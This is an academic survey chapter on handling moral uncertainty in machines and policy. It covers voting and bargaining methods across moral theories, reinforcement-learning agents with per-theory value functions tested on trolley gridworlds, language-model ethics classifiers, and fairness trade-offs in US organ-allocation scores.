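The third condition, Arrow's, is often called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It applies when the rankings change but the list of options stays fixed, so it differs from the requirement that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn against confusing the two.

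The Borda rule violates Arrow's condition. At p = 0.6, with the rest of the credence in maximin, A beats C by 0.4 to 0. If alpha-fairness at α = 2 replaces maximin, it ranks the plans C, B, A. It places C above A, as maximin did, yet C now wins by 0.8 to 0.4. The change in winner seems reasonable, since alpha-fairness ranks C first and maximin ranked it second, but Arrow's condition forbids the method from using that information.

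The theorem still applies when theories replace voters, even if the theories have unequal credences. A method that uses only rankings must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. The Borda rule violates the third, and My Favourite Theory violates the fourth, which excludes a dictator. Violating the fourth condition is a weaker objection here than in politics, because overruling a moral theory doesn't wrong anyone. The case of the ten alphas is a better reason to reject My Favourite Theory.

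If moral theories' scores share a scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness can combine them and meet all four of Arrow's conditions, because it uses more information than the rankings contain. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds if we know the sizes of the gaps within each ranking but can't compare them between rankings. Anyone who denies that theories can be compared therefore has to give up one of Arrow's conditions.

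### A parliament of theories

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and one acts on the result. He left most of the rules open, and a later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, calls the method "under-specified".

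Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, supply some of the missing rules. They suggest proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Under majority voting, a theory with more than half the delegates would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. With proportional chances, even a small delegation might win, so everyone has a reason to look for a compromise.

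The clinic plans show how this works, if we again use the total and the lowest level as the two theories' scores and average them over lotteries. With 50 delegates on each side and no deal, plans A and B are equally likely to win, so the expected total is 18 and the expected lowest level is 3. Plan C has a total of 19 and a lowest level of 4, so both sides gain by voting for it.

With 70 utilitarian delegates and 30 maximin delegates, the lottery without a deal gives the utilitarians 19.2 and the maximin delegates 2.2. The utilitarians would now reject a unanimous vote for C, which gives them only 19. But both sides gain from any deal that gives C between 40 and 90 of the 100 votes and A the rest.

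A real lottery could select an option with hardly any support. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they never find out.

This makes the decision depend on details of the deal that Newberry and Ord don't specify. If the delegates give C 45 votes, A wins, and if they give it 55, C wins. The utilitarians make concessions only because they believe the lottery will decide the outcome. If they knew the real rule, they would use their 70 votes to choose A. A designer would have to explain why a machine should act on a bargain that depends on this false belief.

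Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than averaging at finding compromises. Averaging never selects a plan with a total of 18 and a lowest level of 2.5, whatever the credences and units, because A or B always has a higher average. They think such a middle plan can be the right choice when each extreme is barely acceptable under one theory. But their delegates would also reject it if they judge lotteries by average score. If the delegates are evenly split, the lottery without a deal is a coin toss between A and B, which gives an average total of 18 and an average lowest level of 3. At any other split, the lottery is better than the middle plan for one side.

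### Trading across decisions

Bargaining is more useful when there are several decisions to make. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also spend a fixed budget on either preventing human extinction or helping local homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score and the second is the common-sense score.

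| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work against extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Fund help for homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the parliament takes the two decisions separately, neither side has anything to trade. Each option gets an even chance, and both theories score 0 on average. If it takes them together, the utilitarian delegates can vote to let the two die in return for votes to spend the money on preventing extinction. Both theories then score 9, and each side wins on the issue it considers more important. Nobody has to compare the theories, because each side compares the two issues only by its own standards.

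The drawback is that the verdict depends on how someone divides up the decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault, because there is no uniquely correct way to divide them. Averaging avoids the problem if the theories' scale is fixed in advance, but variance normalisation has it if the program normalises each decision separately, since Jenny's two theories then tie on both issues.

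Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that decides one issue at a time can make a series of choices that is ranked below another available series by every theory, while a parliament that decides everything at once faces an impossibly complex problem. They recommend using common sense about which decisions to put before the parliament. The designers of an automated system have to make that judgement in advance. For example, delegates can trade if they set the rules for allocating a whole year's livers, but not if the program allocates one liver at a time.

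Separate votes can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they think it is almost unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, is too timid about them, or has circular preferences like these.

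### Multiplying the gains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the votes and keep the bargaining. They adapt a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The program picks the option with the highest value of

(s₁ − d₁)^p × (s₂ − d₂)^(1−p)

where s₁ and s₂ are the option's scores under the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the scores of the disagreement point, meaning whatever would happen if the theories failed to agree. The rule excludes any option that is worse than the disagreement point under either theory. It needs no common unit, because doubling all of one theory's scores multiplies every option's product by the same amount.

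Suppose that plan D, which leaves every group at 0, takes effect if there is no agreement. With equal credences, we can rank the plans by multiplying each plan's total by its lowest level. The products are 21 for A, 75 for B and 76 for C, so C wins narrowly. C also wins at p = 0.7, and A wins only when p is above about 0.93.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow the agent to choose a lottery. At equal credences, a lottery with a 62.5% chance of C and a 37.5% chance of B has an expected total of 17.5 and an expected lowest level of 4.375. The product of these is about 76.6, slightly higher than the product for choosing C with certainty.

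The rule avoids comparisons between theories, but it still requires the sizes of the gaps between options within each theory, which maximin doesn't provide. If we score B, C, A and D as 3, 2, 1 and 0 under maximin, the products for A, B and C become 21, 45 and 38, and B wins.

Multiplication also gives any theory with nonzero credence a kind of veto. A plan of (10, 10, 0) has a product of zero even if the credence in maximin is only one in a million, so a program restricted to single plans would choose C, or even B, over it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say their approach resists fanaticism better than averaging does but isn't immune. The risk is greatest when disagreement would be far worse than any available option according to the plausible theory, but only slightly worse according to the implausible one.

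### What happens if the theories disagree?

When a union negotiates with an employer, the disagreement point is a matter of fact, such as a strike. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so they have no factual disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the task is just to find a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory results. They consider several, and the table compares three of them for the clinic plans at equal credences.

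| If there is no agreement | Total and lowest level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority serves nobody (plan D) | 0, 0 | 21 | 75 | 76 |
| Each theory gets its lowest score among A, B and C | 15, 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A coin toss decides between A and B | 18, 3 | excluded | excluded | 1 |

Plan C wins in every row, but not every method still picks it when the credences change. At p = 0.7, the lottery between the theories' favourites gives A a 70% chance and B 30%. No single plan is better than this lottery for both theories, as the utilitarian delegates found in the parliament. The Nash rule then gives a lottery with a 55% chance of C and 45% of A.

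Using each theory's lowest score as the disagreement point again lets an option that no theory favours change the result. At p = 0.4, C wins when the options are A, B and C, but adding plan D lowers the disagreement point from (15, 1) to (0, 0), and B wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the disagreement point without counting options that another option beats under every theory. They point out that the same remedy can be applied to variance normalisation. Adding plan D would then no longer change that method's choice from A to C at p = 0.7.

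Plan D has the advantage that it could happen, since an authority that can't decide may do nothing. But it is hard to see why the harm of doing nothing should determine how much influence a theory has over the choice between A and C when everyone agrees that the authority should do something.

The lottery between the theories' favourites is easier to defend, because it depends on the credences and guarantees each theory at least what its share of the chances would give it. But this defence assumes that theories are owed a share, and Sepielli's objection to Lockhart's method, that nobody can be unfair to a theory, applies here too. The guarantee makes more sense if the purpose is to settle a dispute between people who hold the theories, but then the delegates should represent those people rather than anyone's credences.

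Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another objection to their own method. Suppose a donor is divided between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Averaging gives all the money to one cause, unless the two tie. The Nash rule, with each theory's lowest score as the disagreement point, splits the money in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this kind of split intuitively attractive and say that philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars.

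But a weighted lottery that sends all the money to one cause satisfies the rule equally well. Few people who want to split their donations would accept such a lottery, so the rule doesn't capture what they like about splitting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of averaging.

### A test on self-driving car dilemmas

In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) tried Borda voting on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Respondents chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, given who would die in each case. The researchers used the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas.

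The researchers wrote six principles as simple rules. Under the three utilitarian rules, the car had to save the most lives of any kind, the most human lives, or the most years of human life. Under the other three, it had to sacrifice its passengers before pedestrians, do the same but otherwise avoid swerving, or save pedestrians who were crossing legally. The researchers estimated each person's credence in a principle from how often that person's choices fitted it. They then divided the 100 delegates of a parliament among the principles in proportion to these credences, using each individual's credences in one version and the average across all respondents in another.

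The study compared Borda voting with a majority vote and My Favourite Theory by counting how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. It didn't compare Borda voting with maximising expected choiceworthiness, because Kuilman and colleagues treat Borda voting as a way of doing that. They report that Borda voting seemed effective on average, but say it would be misleading to claim that it was significantly better.

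Their restraint is justified. Each dilemma had only two options, so the test did not involve ranking several options, which is what distinguishes the Borda rule from simpler votes. Here it differed from a majority vote mainly in letting delegates give both options zero points when their principle didn't settle the case. The measure of success also favours the method. A delegate gives an option 1 point if it respects her principle and −1 if it violates it, so the Borda rule already tends to select options that respect many principles and violate few.

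Kuilman and colleagues are more worried about what goes into the vote. They left out virtue ethics because they could not turn it into a rule, so people who think in those terms were not properly represented. The survey also treated deaths as certain, whereas a real car would face probabilities of injury and death. A car might learn the wrong version of a principle, such as protecting anyone who is halfway across the road instead of anyone crossing legally. They advise using such voting systems with caution and say other problems, including how to set the credences, should be solved first.

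## Agents trained to follow several theories at once

The methods described so far choose once from a list of finished plans. A robot instead takes many small actions, and each one affects what it can do later. Engineers often train the program that controls a robot by reinforcement learning. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error it learns a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state, to maximize its total reward.

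In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) describe their work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. They replace the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness score for each theory, so the same action might score −1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology.

### One policy, several value functions

An action's score has to reflect its later consequences as well as its immediate result. Each theory therefore has its own value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total choiceworthiness, according to that theory, of taking action a in state s and of everything that follows. Because the agent has only one policy, each estimate has to be based on the later actions that this shared policy would choose.

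In one test, the agent can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but it must first lie to a guard who protects him. Under utilitarianism the lie doesn't matter, while under deontology it is bad and the push is much worse. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates each theory's values as if that theory would also control the next step. The utilitarian value of lying is therefore too high, because it is calculated as if the push will follow. The agent often lied and then didn't push, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. When Ecoffet and Lehman instead used SARSA, which updates each theory's values with the action that the shared policy actually takes next, this behaviour almost disappeared.

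If the theories share a scale, the designer can add their scores, weighted by credence, and train an ordinary agent on the sum. Otherwise, the agent's choices again depend on the units used for each theory's scores. In the classic trolley problem described below, with five people at risk, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save them is 0.2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten raises that threshold to about 0.71.

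### Nash voting

In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. All the networks get the same voting budget for an episode (one run of the simulation from start to finish). At each step a network can vote for or against every available action, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The networks train against one another, each to maximise its own theory's score. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

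The program scales the votes by credence, not the budgets, because scaling the budgets could make the result depend on how someone counts the theories. Suppose a vote uses up the square of its size from a theory's budget, and utilitarianism and deontology have budgets of 0.6 and 0.4. They can cast votes of 0.77 and 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, each version can cast a vote of 0.45, and together they outvote utilitarianism.

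Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on trolley problems in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of square tiles. In the classic version, the trolley will hit X people unless the agent steps on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. During training, X varied between 1 and 10.

| Classic trolley problem | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (X people harmed) | −X | 0 |
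| Flip the switch (one person harmed) | −1 | −1 |

The case for flipping the switch is much stronger when X is 10 than when it is just above 1, but under Nash voting the theory with the higher credence always determined the action, whatever the value of X. Each network had only one important decision to vote on, so it used its whole voting budget on the action its theory favoured, even when little was at stake. When the researchers put two trolley problems in each episode and didn't reveal the second X in advance, the networks learned to save votes if the stakes in the first problem were low, and the first decision became somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

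A second test added a compromise.

| Double trolley problem | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man (one person harmed) | −1 | −4 |
| Flip the switch (two people harmed) | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing (X people harmed) | −X | 0 |

When X is 10, flipping the switch is nearly as good as pushing according to utilitarianism, and much less bad than pushing according to deontology. Nash voting almost never selected this compromise, because the network for the more credible theory could always impose its first choice. The compromise did sometimes win when networks were trained to face any of several opponents, including one for an invented theory. This suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem. Networks trained to win on a theory's behalf can vote tactically, although MacAskill and colleagues are right that theories themselves can't.

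### Variance voting

Variance voting prevents tactics by calculating the votes directly from the value functions. It extends variance normalisation to a series of decisions. An action's total is the sum, over all theories, of

credence × (Q(s, a) − m) / σ

where m is the theory's mean value for the actions available in the current state. The divisor σ is the square root of the variance averaged over all the states the agent encounters.

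The averaging lets the stakes affect the decision because it keeps the divisor the same in every state, so a large gap between two options remains larger than a small one. If a program instead normalises two options on their own, it always puts one a standard deviation above the mean and the other a standard deviation below. The gap is then the same whether X is 1.1 or 10, and the program follows the theory with the higher credence.

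The size of the effect can be seen in a simplified version of the classic problem, where each episode contains a single choice and X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10. The utilitarian divisor is then about 2.6 and the deontological one is 0.5.

| X | Credence in utilitarianism needed to flip the switch, normalising each choice separately | The same, normalising over all values of X |
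|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The trained agents took more steps per episode, so their thresholds differed, but the pattern was the same. In the double trolley problem, variance voting also chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and did so more readily as X rose.

Ecoffet and Lehman derive this rule from Nash voting. They assume that each vote uses up its square from the theory's budget, that the series of states is fixed, and that a network can only shift or scale its theory's value function. Adding the same amount to every vote in a state doesn't change the winner, so the best shift is the one that uses the least budget, which is subtracting the mean. The network then scales the votes until they use the whole budget. Since all the budgets are equal, every theory has the same average squared vote, and therefore the same average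 variance.

A theory's weight under this rule is also the same for every action, so the agent never takes an action when another is better according to every theory. An agent can make that mistake with the weights in *Accounting for Context*, which vary from action to action.

### The doomsday option

In another test, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event that harmed a large number of people. The event scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, and the agent never chose it. But adding this option changed many of the agent's decisions from flipping the switch to doing nothing, much as adding the useless plan D changed the choice between clinic plans.

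In the simplified version, doomsday multiplies the utilitarian divisor by about 54 and the deontological one by only 9. When X is 10, this raises the credence needed to flip the switch from 0.37 to 0.78. Averaging over many states doesn't help, because doomsday is available in all of them.

Nash voting was immune in this test. A designer could also delete any option that every theory ranks below another, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this remedy is fragile, because adding a third theory that favors doomsday would bring the option back, however small the credence in that theory. They mention calculating the variance only from actions the agent actually takes, but leave this for later work, and they doubt that a complete solution exists because of Arrow's theorem.

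They also reject proportional-chances voting, which chooses a theory by lottery at each step, with chances equal to the credences. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet for good. An agent that could do this at any step would have about a 63% chance of doing it within 1,000 steps. The method is therefore unsafe for a machine that acts every second, though it may be harmless in an imaginary parliament that meets once.

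### What the trolley experiments leave open

The results are less conclusive than they look because the worlds are tiny, the researchers wrote the scores by hand, and they trained each variant only once. Some agents never settled on a stable policy, especially under Nash voting. In these cases, the researchers presented the result they judged closest to the equilibrium.

Variance voting can also keep switching between policies, because the divisors depend on which states the agent visits, which in turn depend on the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which two equally credible theories disagree about the first step. Whichever theory wins, the states that follow lower the other theory's average variance and so strengthen its votes. The agent then switches to the other theory's choice, which reverses the advantage and makes the agent switch back. A policy that chooses at random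 would be stable, but their algorithm can't learn one.

The experiments use only utilitarianism and deontology, with deontology modeled as finite penalties for harm the agent causes rather than an absolute ban. With enough people on the tracks, a variance-voting agent may therefore flip the switch and harm the bystander even if deontology has the higher credence.

The credences come from the designer or a survey. Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks on many different credences, so a designer can change them later without retraining, but nothing the agent observes changes its credences. An earlier agent, modeled by David Abel and colleagues, could resolve its moral uncertainty by asking. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses their model of a problem called "Cake or Death", in which the agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people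 a cake or to kill them. A companion knows the answer, so the best policy is to ask first, but no such companion exists for the choice between utilitarianism and deontology.

Once the divisors stop changing, a variance-voting agent learns the same behaviour as an ordinary agent trained on one weighted sum of the theories' scores. An observer therefore can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is uncertain between two theories or certain of a blend, as with the program that mixes a plan's total and its minimum. The separate value functions still let a designer change the credences and see which theory favoured an action. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason, whereas promises and harms seem to be different kinds. Separate value functions partly answer this objection, but each theory still combines a promise and a harm into one number.

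*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation by letting each theory use its own form of evaluation, so an absolute ban can return "violated" or "not violated" instead of a penalty. The program plans with known probabilities instead of learning by trial and error. The designer ranks the theories instead of assigning them credences, and can rank theories equally to express uncertainty between them. For each possible result of a plan, the program checks whether another plan's result is better under some theory, and whether that other plan was also better under the same theory in advance. If both are true, the program counts an objection, unless the original plan is better under a higher-ranked theory. It then selects the plan with the lowest total of objections, each weighted by the probability of the result it applies to.

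The researchers tested this ranking approach on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. The plan put Carla at no risk when her interests ranked above Hal's, but when their interests ranked equally, it put her at the same risk as when Hal's came first. The plan still involved stealing after the researchers added an absolute ban on theft with equal rank. Ranking avoids the problem of units, but it can't distinguish a credence of 0.9 from one of 0.6. A lower-ranked theory also can't change the outcome when a higher-ranked one favours a particular plan, even if much more is at stake under the lower-ranked theory.

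### Maximin over time

Maximin would be hard to add to Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, because reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step. This suits utilitarianism, since total wellbeing over a year is the sum of the totals for each day. But the wellbeing of whoever is worst off over the year is not the sum of each day's lowest level.

Suppose a system distributes something useful to two people over two rounds. In each round it can give 1 unit to one person or 0.4 to each.

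| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Totals | Sum of the two minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Take turns | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

An agent whose reward is each round's minimum will split both times, although both people would get more by taking turns.

Rewarding the agent at the end with the lower of the two totals isn't enough if the state doesn't record what happened earlier. The usual algorithms rely on a principle of Richard Bellman's, which Kolker and colleagues state as a condition. If a policy's value is an expected sum of scores, some policy is best from every state, and the agent can find it using the present state and the values of the states that may follow. Here the right choice in round 2 depends on who received the unit in round 1. An agent that can't tell the rounds apart could toss a coin each time, but half the time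 one person would get both units, so the lower total would average 0.5. A fixed schedule would solve this small example, but not one in which deliveries sometimes fail.

Including each person's total so far in the state fixes this. The agent can then give the next unit to the second person after (1, 0) and to the first after (0, 1). Its reward at each step can be the increase in the lowest total, which is 0 in the first round and 1 in the second if each person receives one unit. These rewards add up to the final lowest total, so ordinary algorithms work again.

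Tracking each person's total greatly increases the number of states. If a system gives one unit per round to one of ten people, there are about 4.3 trillion possible sets of totals after 100 rounds. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) study the related aim of maximising the geometric mean of everyone's accumulated rewards. This ranks outcomes by the product of those rewards, as alpha-fairness does at α = 1. They prove that even approximating the best expected result is computationally intractable in general. In experiments, their algorithm, which can take different actions in the same state at different times, still did better than methods that maximise a weighted sum or always act the same way in a given state.

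The designer also has to decide whether the minimum applies to expected or actual totals. If the system tosses a coin in each round, both people have an expected total of 1, the same as if they take turns, but half the time one of them ends up with nothing. A rule that maximises the lowest expected total ranks the two policies equally, while one that maximises the expected lowest total ranks taking turns higher. Defenders of maximin face the same choice because of Harsanyi's theorem.

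The per-round minimum is sometimes closer to what a defender of maximin wants than accumulated totals are. If the good is food, for example, a double portion in the second round doesn't help a person who got none in the first and starved.

### Combining text models

A designer supplies the scores for the agents above, but Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, tried to obtain them from text. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa-v3, one each on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue sections of ETHICS, a collection of moral examples written by crowdworkers. The first model scores the wellbeing in a described action, and the second estimates the probability that the action is permissible. The third picks the most fitting of 695 character traits and scores the action by how positive that trait is.

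The program divides each model's scores by their standard deviation over the available options, then combines the three models' scores by expected choiceworthiness. It weights the models equally because philosophers in a large survey were about equally divided among the three approaches. When there are only two options, the scaling makes the gap between their scores the same size for every model, so the program takes a majority vote of the three models, unless one of them is indifferent.

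The researchers measured how often each system agreed with everyday moral judgements in another section of ETHICS, where guessing would score 50%.

| System | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Deontology model | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism model | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics model | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

The improvement is real but is weak evidence about moral uncertainty. A majority vote of three classifiers with these accuracies would be right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent, whatever they were classifying. Agreement with common sense is also an odd target, since Takeshita and colleagues turned to ethical theories partly because common sense may be wrong.

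They also asked three philosophy PhD students to compare the combined system with Delphi, the model trained on crowdsourced judgements. The students approved of the combined system's answer for 14 of 16 pairs of actions and of Delphi's for 13. All three thought neither system would help an expert, and two thought neither would help anyone else, because neither gives reasons.

Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not represent the theories well. For example, the crowdworkers judged only the wellbeing of the person in each sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. The researchers also didn't test moral dilemmas, where the choice of theory matters most.

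Another way to combine scores is to use language models as the judges. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges the moral scores of several models into a consensus, accounting for how reliable each model seems, and adjusts models whose scores persistently differ from it. This may correct a model that misreads a story. But if a model's scores differ because it gives more weight to a minority theory, the adjustment removes a view that a morally uncertain system should keep at a small weight.

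## Automated allocation of organs, risk and prediction errors

In March 2023, the United States began to rank candidates for donor lungs by a single number, the lung Composite Allocation Score. Until then, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, had sorted candidates into ordered groups by features such as blood type and distance from the donor, and compared medical scores only within each group. The new system has no groups, so a very sick candidate far away can outrank a healthier one nearby.

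### Urgency and benefit in the lung score

A computer rates each candidate from 0 to 100% on eight attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* lists the current weights, which date from May 2026. (HRSA is the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network.)

| Attribute | Weight | What earns the points |
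|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 23.61 | Few expected days of life in the next year without a transplant |
| Survival after a transplant | 23.61 | Many expected days of life in the five years after it |
| Age | 18.89 | Joining the list before turning 18 |
| Placement efficiency | 15.00 | A hospital close to the donor |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 4.72 each | Few compatible donors |
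| Past donation | 4.72 | Having donated an organ while alive |

The points for survival after a transplant direct lungs to people who will live longer with them, and the points for efficiency save time and money on transport, so both serve total benefit. The waiting-list points serve the worst-off, meaning those closest to death. They also serve total benefit to some extent, because a transplant adds more to the life of someone who would otherwise die soon.

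The other points are harder to assign to either theory. A utilitarian could favour children because they have more years to live, and a defender of maximin could favour them because a child who dies has had the least life. Points for blood type, antibodies and height improve the chances of people who can accept few organs, which looks more like equality of opportunity than either theory. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report more transplants under the new score but lasting disadvantages for people with blood type O or many antibodies, so these points don't fully compensate. Points for past donors repay a gift. Neither utilitarianism nor maximin counts repayment as a reason, though a utilitarian might welcome the incentive to donate.

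The urgency rating is (25^(1−w/365) − 1)/24, where w is the number of days the candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. This curve is steepest for the sickest candidates, which makes the rating prioritarian. Losing one expected day adds about 0.009 points for someone likely to survive the year and about 0.22 for someone on the verge of death. An extra expected day after the transplant always adds about 0.013, so a day on the waiting list counts between two-thirds and 17 times as much as a day after the operation.

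Suppose P and Q, the patients who needed a liver, need lungs instead. P can expect to live five days without a transplant and three years with one, while Q can expect to live two years without a transplant and ten years with one. They are alike in every other respect.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list points | 22.55 | 0 |
| Post-transplant points | 14.16 | 23.61 |
| Sum | 36.71 | 23.61 |

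P ranks first, as under maximin, although giving the lungs to Q would produce ten years of life in total instead of five. Part of the reason is that the score doesn't count survival beyond five years after the operation, so Q's ten years count as five. If further days earned points at the same rate, Q would score 47.20 and rank first. The five-year horizon therefore settles the conflict between the two theories in this case.

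P outranks Q only if P is expected to survive less than about 97 days on the waiting list. If Q had joined the list at 16, the extra 18.89 points would put Q ahead even if P had five days left.

Distance can also change the order, and it now matters much more. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) raised the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15, cut all the other weights in proportion and introduced a steeper distance curve. A candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor now loses 11.25 points compared with one next door, up from 2.8 under the old formula. If P's hospital is that far away and Q's is next door, P now outranks Q only if P is expected to survive 14 days or fewer. The limit used to be 71 days.

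### Kidneys and hearts

OPTN planned a similar score for kidneys, but the project is on hold. According to the kidney committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025), HRSA halted all new work on such scores from 1 July 2025. It wanted OPTN to deal first with organ procurement organisations, which were increasingly skipping candidates and offering organs to people further down the list. HRSA's *A Year in Review* says the pause will last until the remedies are complete. A committee member complained that the two projects could have continued side by side. For now, kidney allocation still uses hard cutoffs, such as matching the best 20% of kidneys with the 20% of candidates who have the longest expected survival.

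A proposed score for allocating hearts gives more priority to the worst-off. It ranks candidates by medical urgency, using five laboratory measurements and four kinds of treatment device. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that Grace Lyden and colleagues used the score to re-rank the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. Among the top-ranked candidates, mortality within six weeks without a transplant was 15.7%, compared with 11.2% under the current system. William Parker, one of the researchers, thinks the change could save more lives. He may be right, because ranking by urgency also increases total benefit if the sickest patients do about as well after the operation as everyone else. It would not increase total benefit in a case like P and Q, where the healthier patient gains far more from the transplant.

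### The price of fairness

In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis define the price of a fair rule as the share of the largest possible total that the rule gives up:

(largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total

They study maximin and proportional fairness. When the set of achievable benefits is convex, proportional fairness maximises the product of everyone's benefits, as alpha-fairness does at α = 1.

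Suppose three groups of patients need the same machine. Groups 1 and 2 can use it at the same time, but group 3 needs a different setting and must use it alone. Each group's benefit equals the share of the day it has the machine.

| Rule | Groups 1 and 2 | Group 3 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1 each | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness | 2/3 each | 1/3 | 1.67 | 17% |
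| Maximin | 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1.5 | 25% |

Giving group 3 an hour takes one hour each from groups 1 and 2. Maximin gives every group the same amount of time regardless of this loss, while proportional fairness partly accounts for it.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, with n parties, the price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n and the price of maximin is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

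| Number of parties | Highest price of proportional fairness | Highest price of maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The machine example reaches the maximin bound for three parties exactly. The bound rises with the number of parties, as an example with nine groups shows. Five of the groups can use the machine together, and the other four must each use it alone. Giving the five compatible groups the whole day produces the largest total, 5. Maximin instead divides the day into five equal parts, one for the five compatible groups and one for each of the others. All nine groups then get 0.2, so the total is 1.8 and the price of fairness is 64%.

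The bounds depend on several assumptions. Any blend of two possible divisions must also be possible, for example by dividing up the time or holding a lottery. Benefits must be measured on the same scale, with a meaningful zero. Most importantly, each party must be able to gain the same amount if it has everything to itself. If one party could gain 100 from the whole resource and another only 1, maximin would give nearly all of it to the second, and the total benefit would be 98% below its maximum with just two parties. Among the clinic plans, choosing B over A gives up 29% of the total, which exceeds the 25% bound. This is possible because group 3 gets at most 5 under any plan, while the other groups can get 10.

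These are also worst cases, so a health authority can't use them to estimate how much benefit would be lost to fairness in practice. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis estimated that loss for kidneys in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013). Their method lets policymakers choose the criteria that earn points and the fairness constraints, such as a minimum share of transplants for some group. It then searches for the number of points per criterion that produces the most extra life-years. In simulations, it produced 8% more extra life-years than a scoring system that American policymakers had recently proposed, with the same criteria and fairness constraints. Relaxing some of the constraints raised the gain to as much as 30%.

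The 8% gain came from better weights, which produced more life from the same kidneys without making the system less fair by the policymakers' own standard. Only the gains from relaxing the constraints measure a conflict between fairness and total benefit, and their size depends on which constraint one drops. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025), which Bertsimas and Trichakis co-wrote, later applied this kind of analysis to the planned kidney score.

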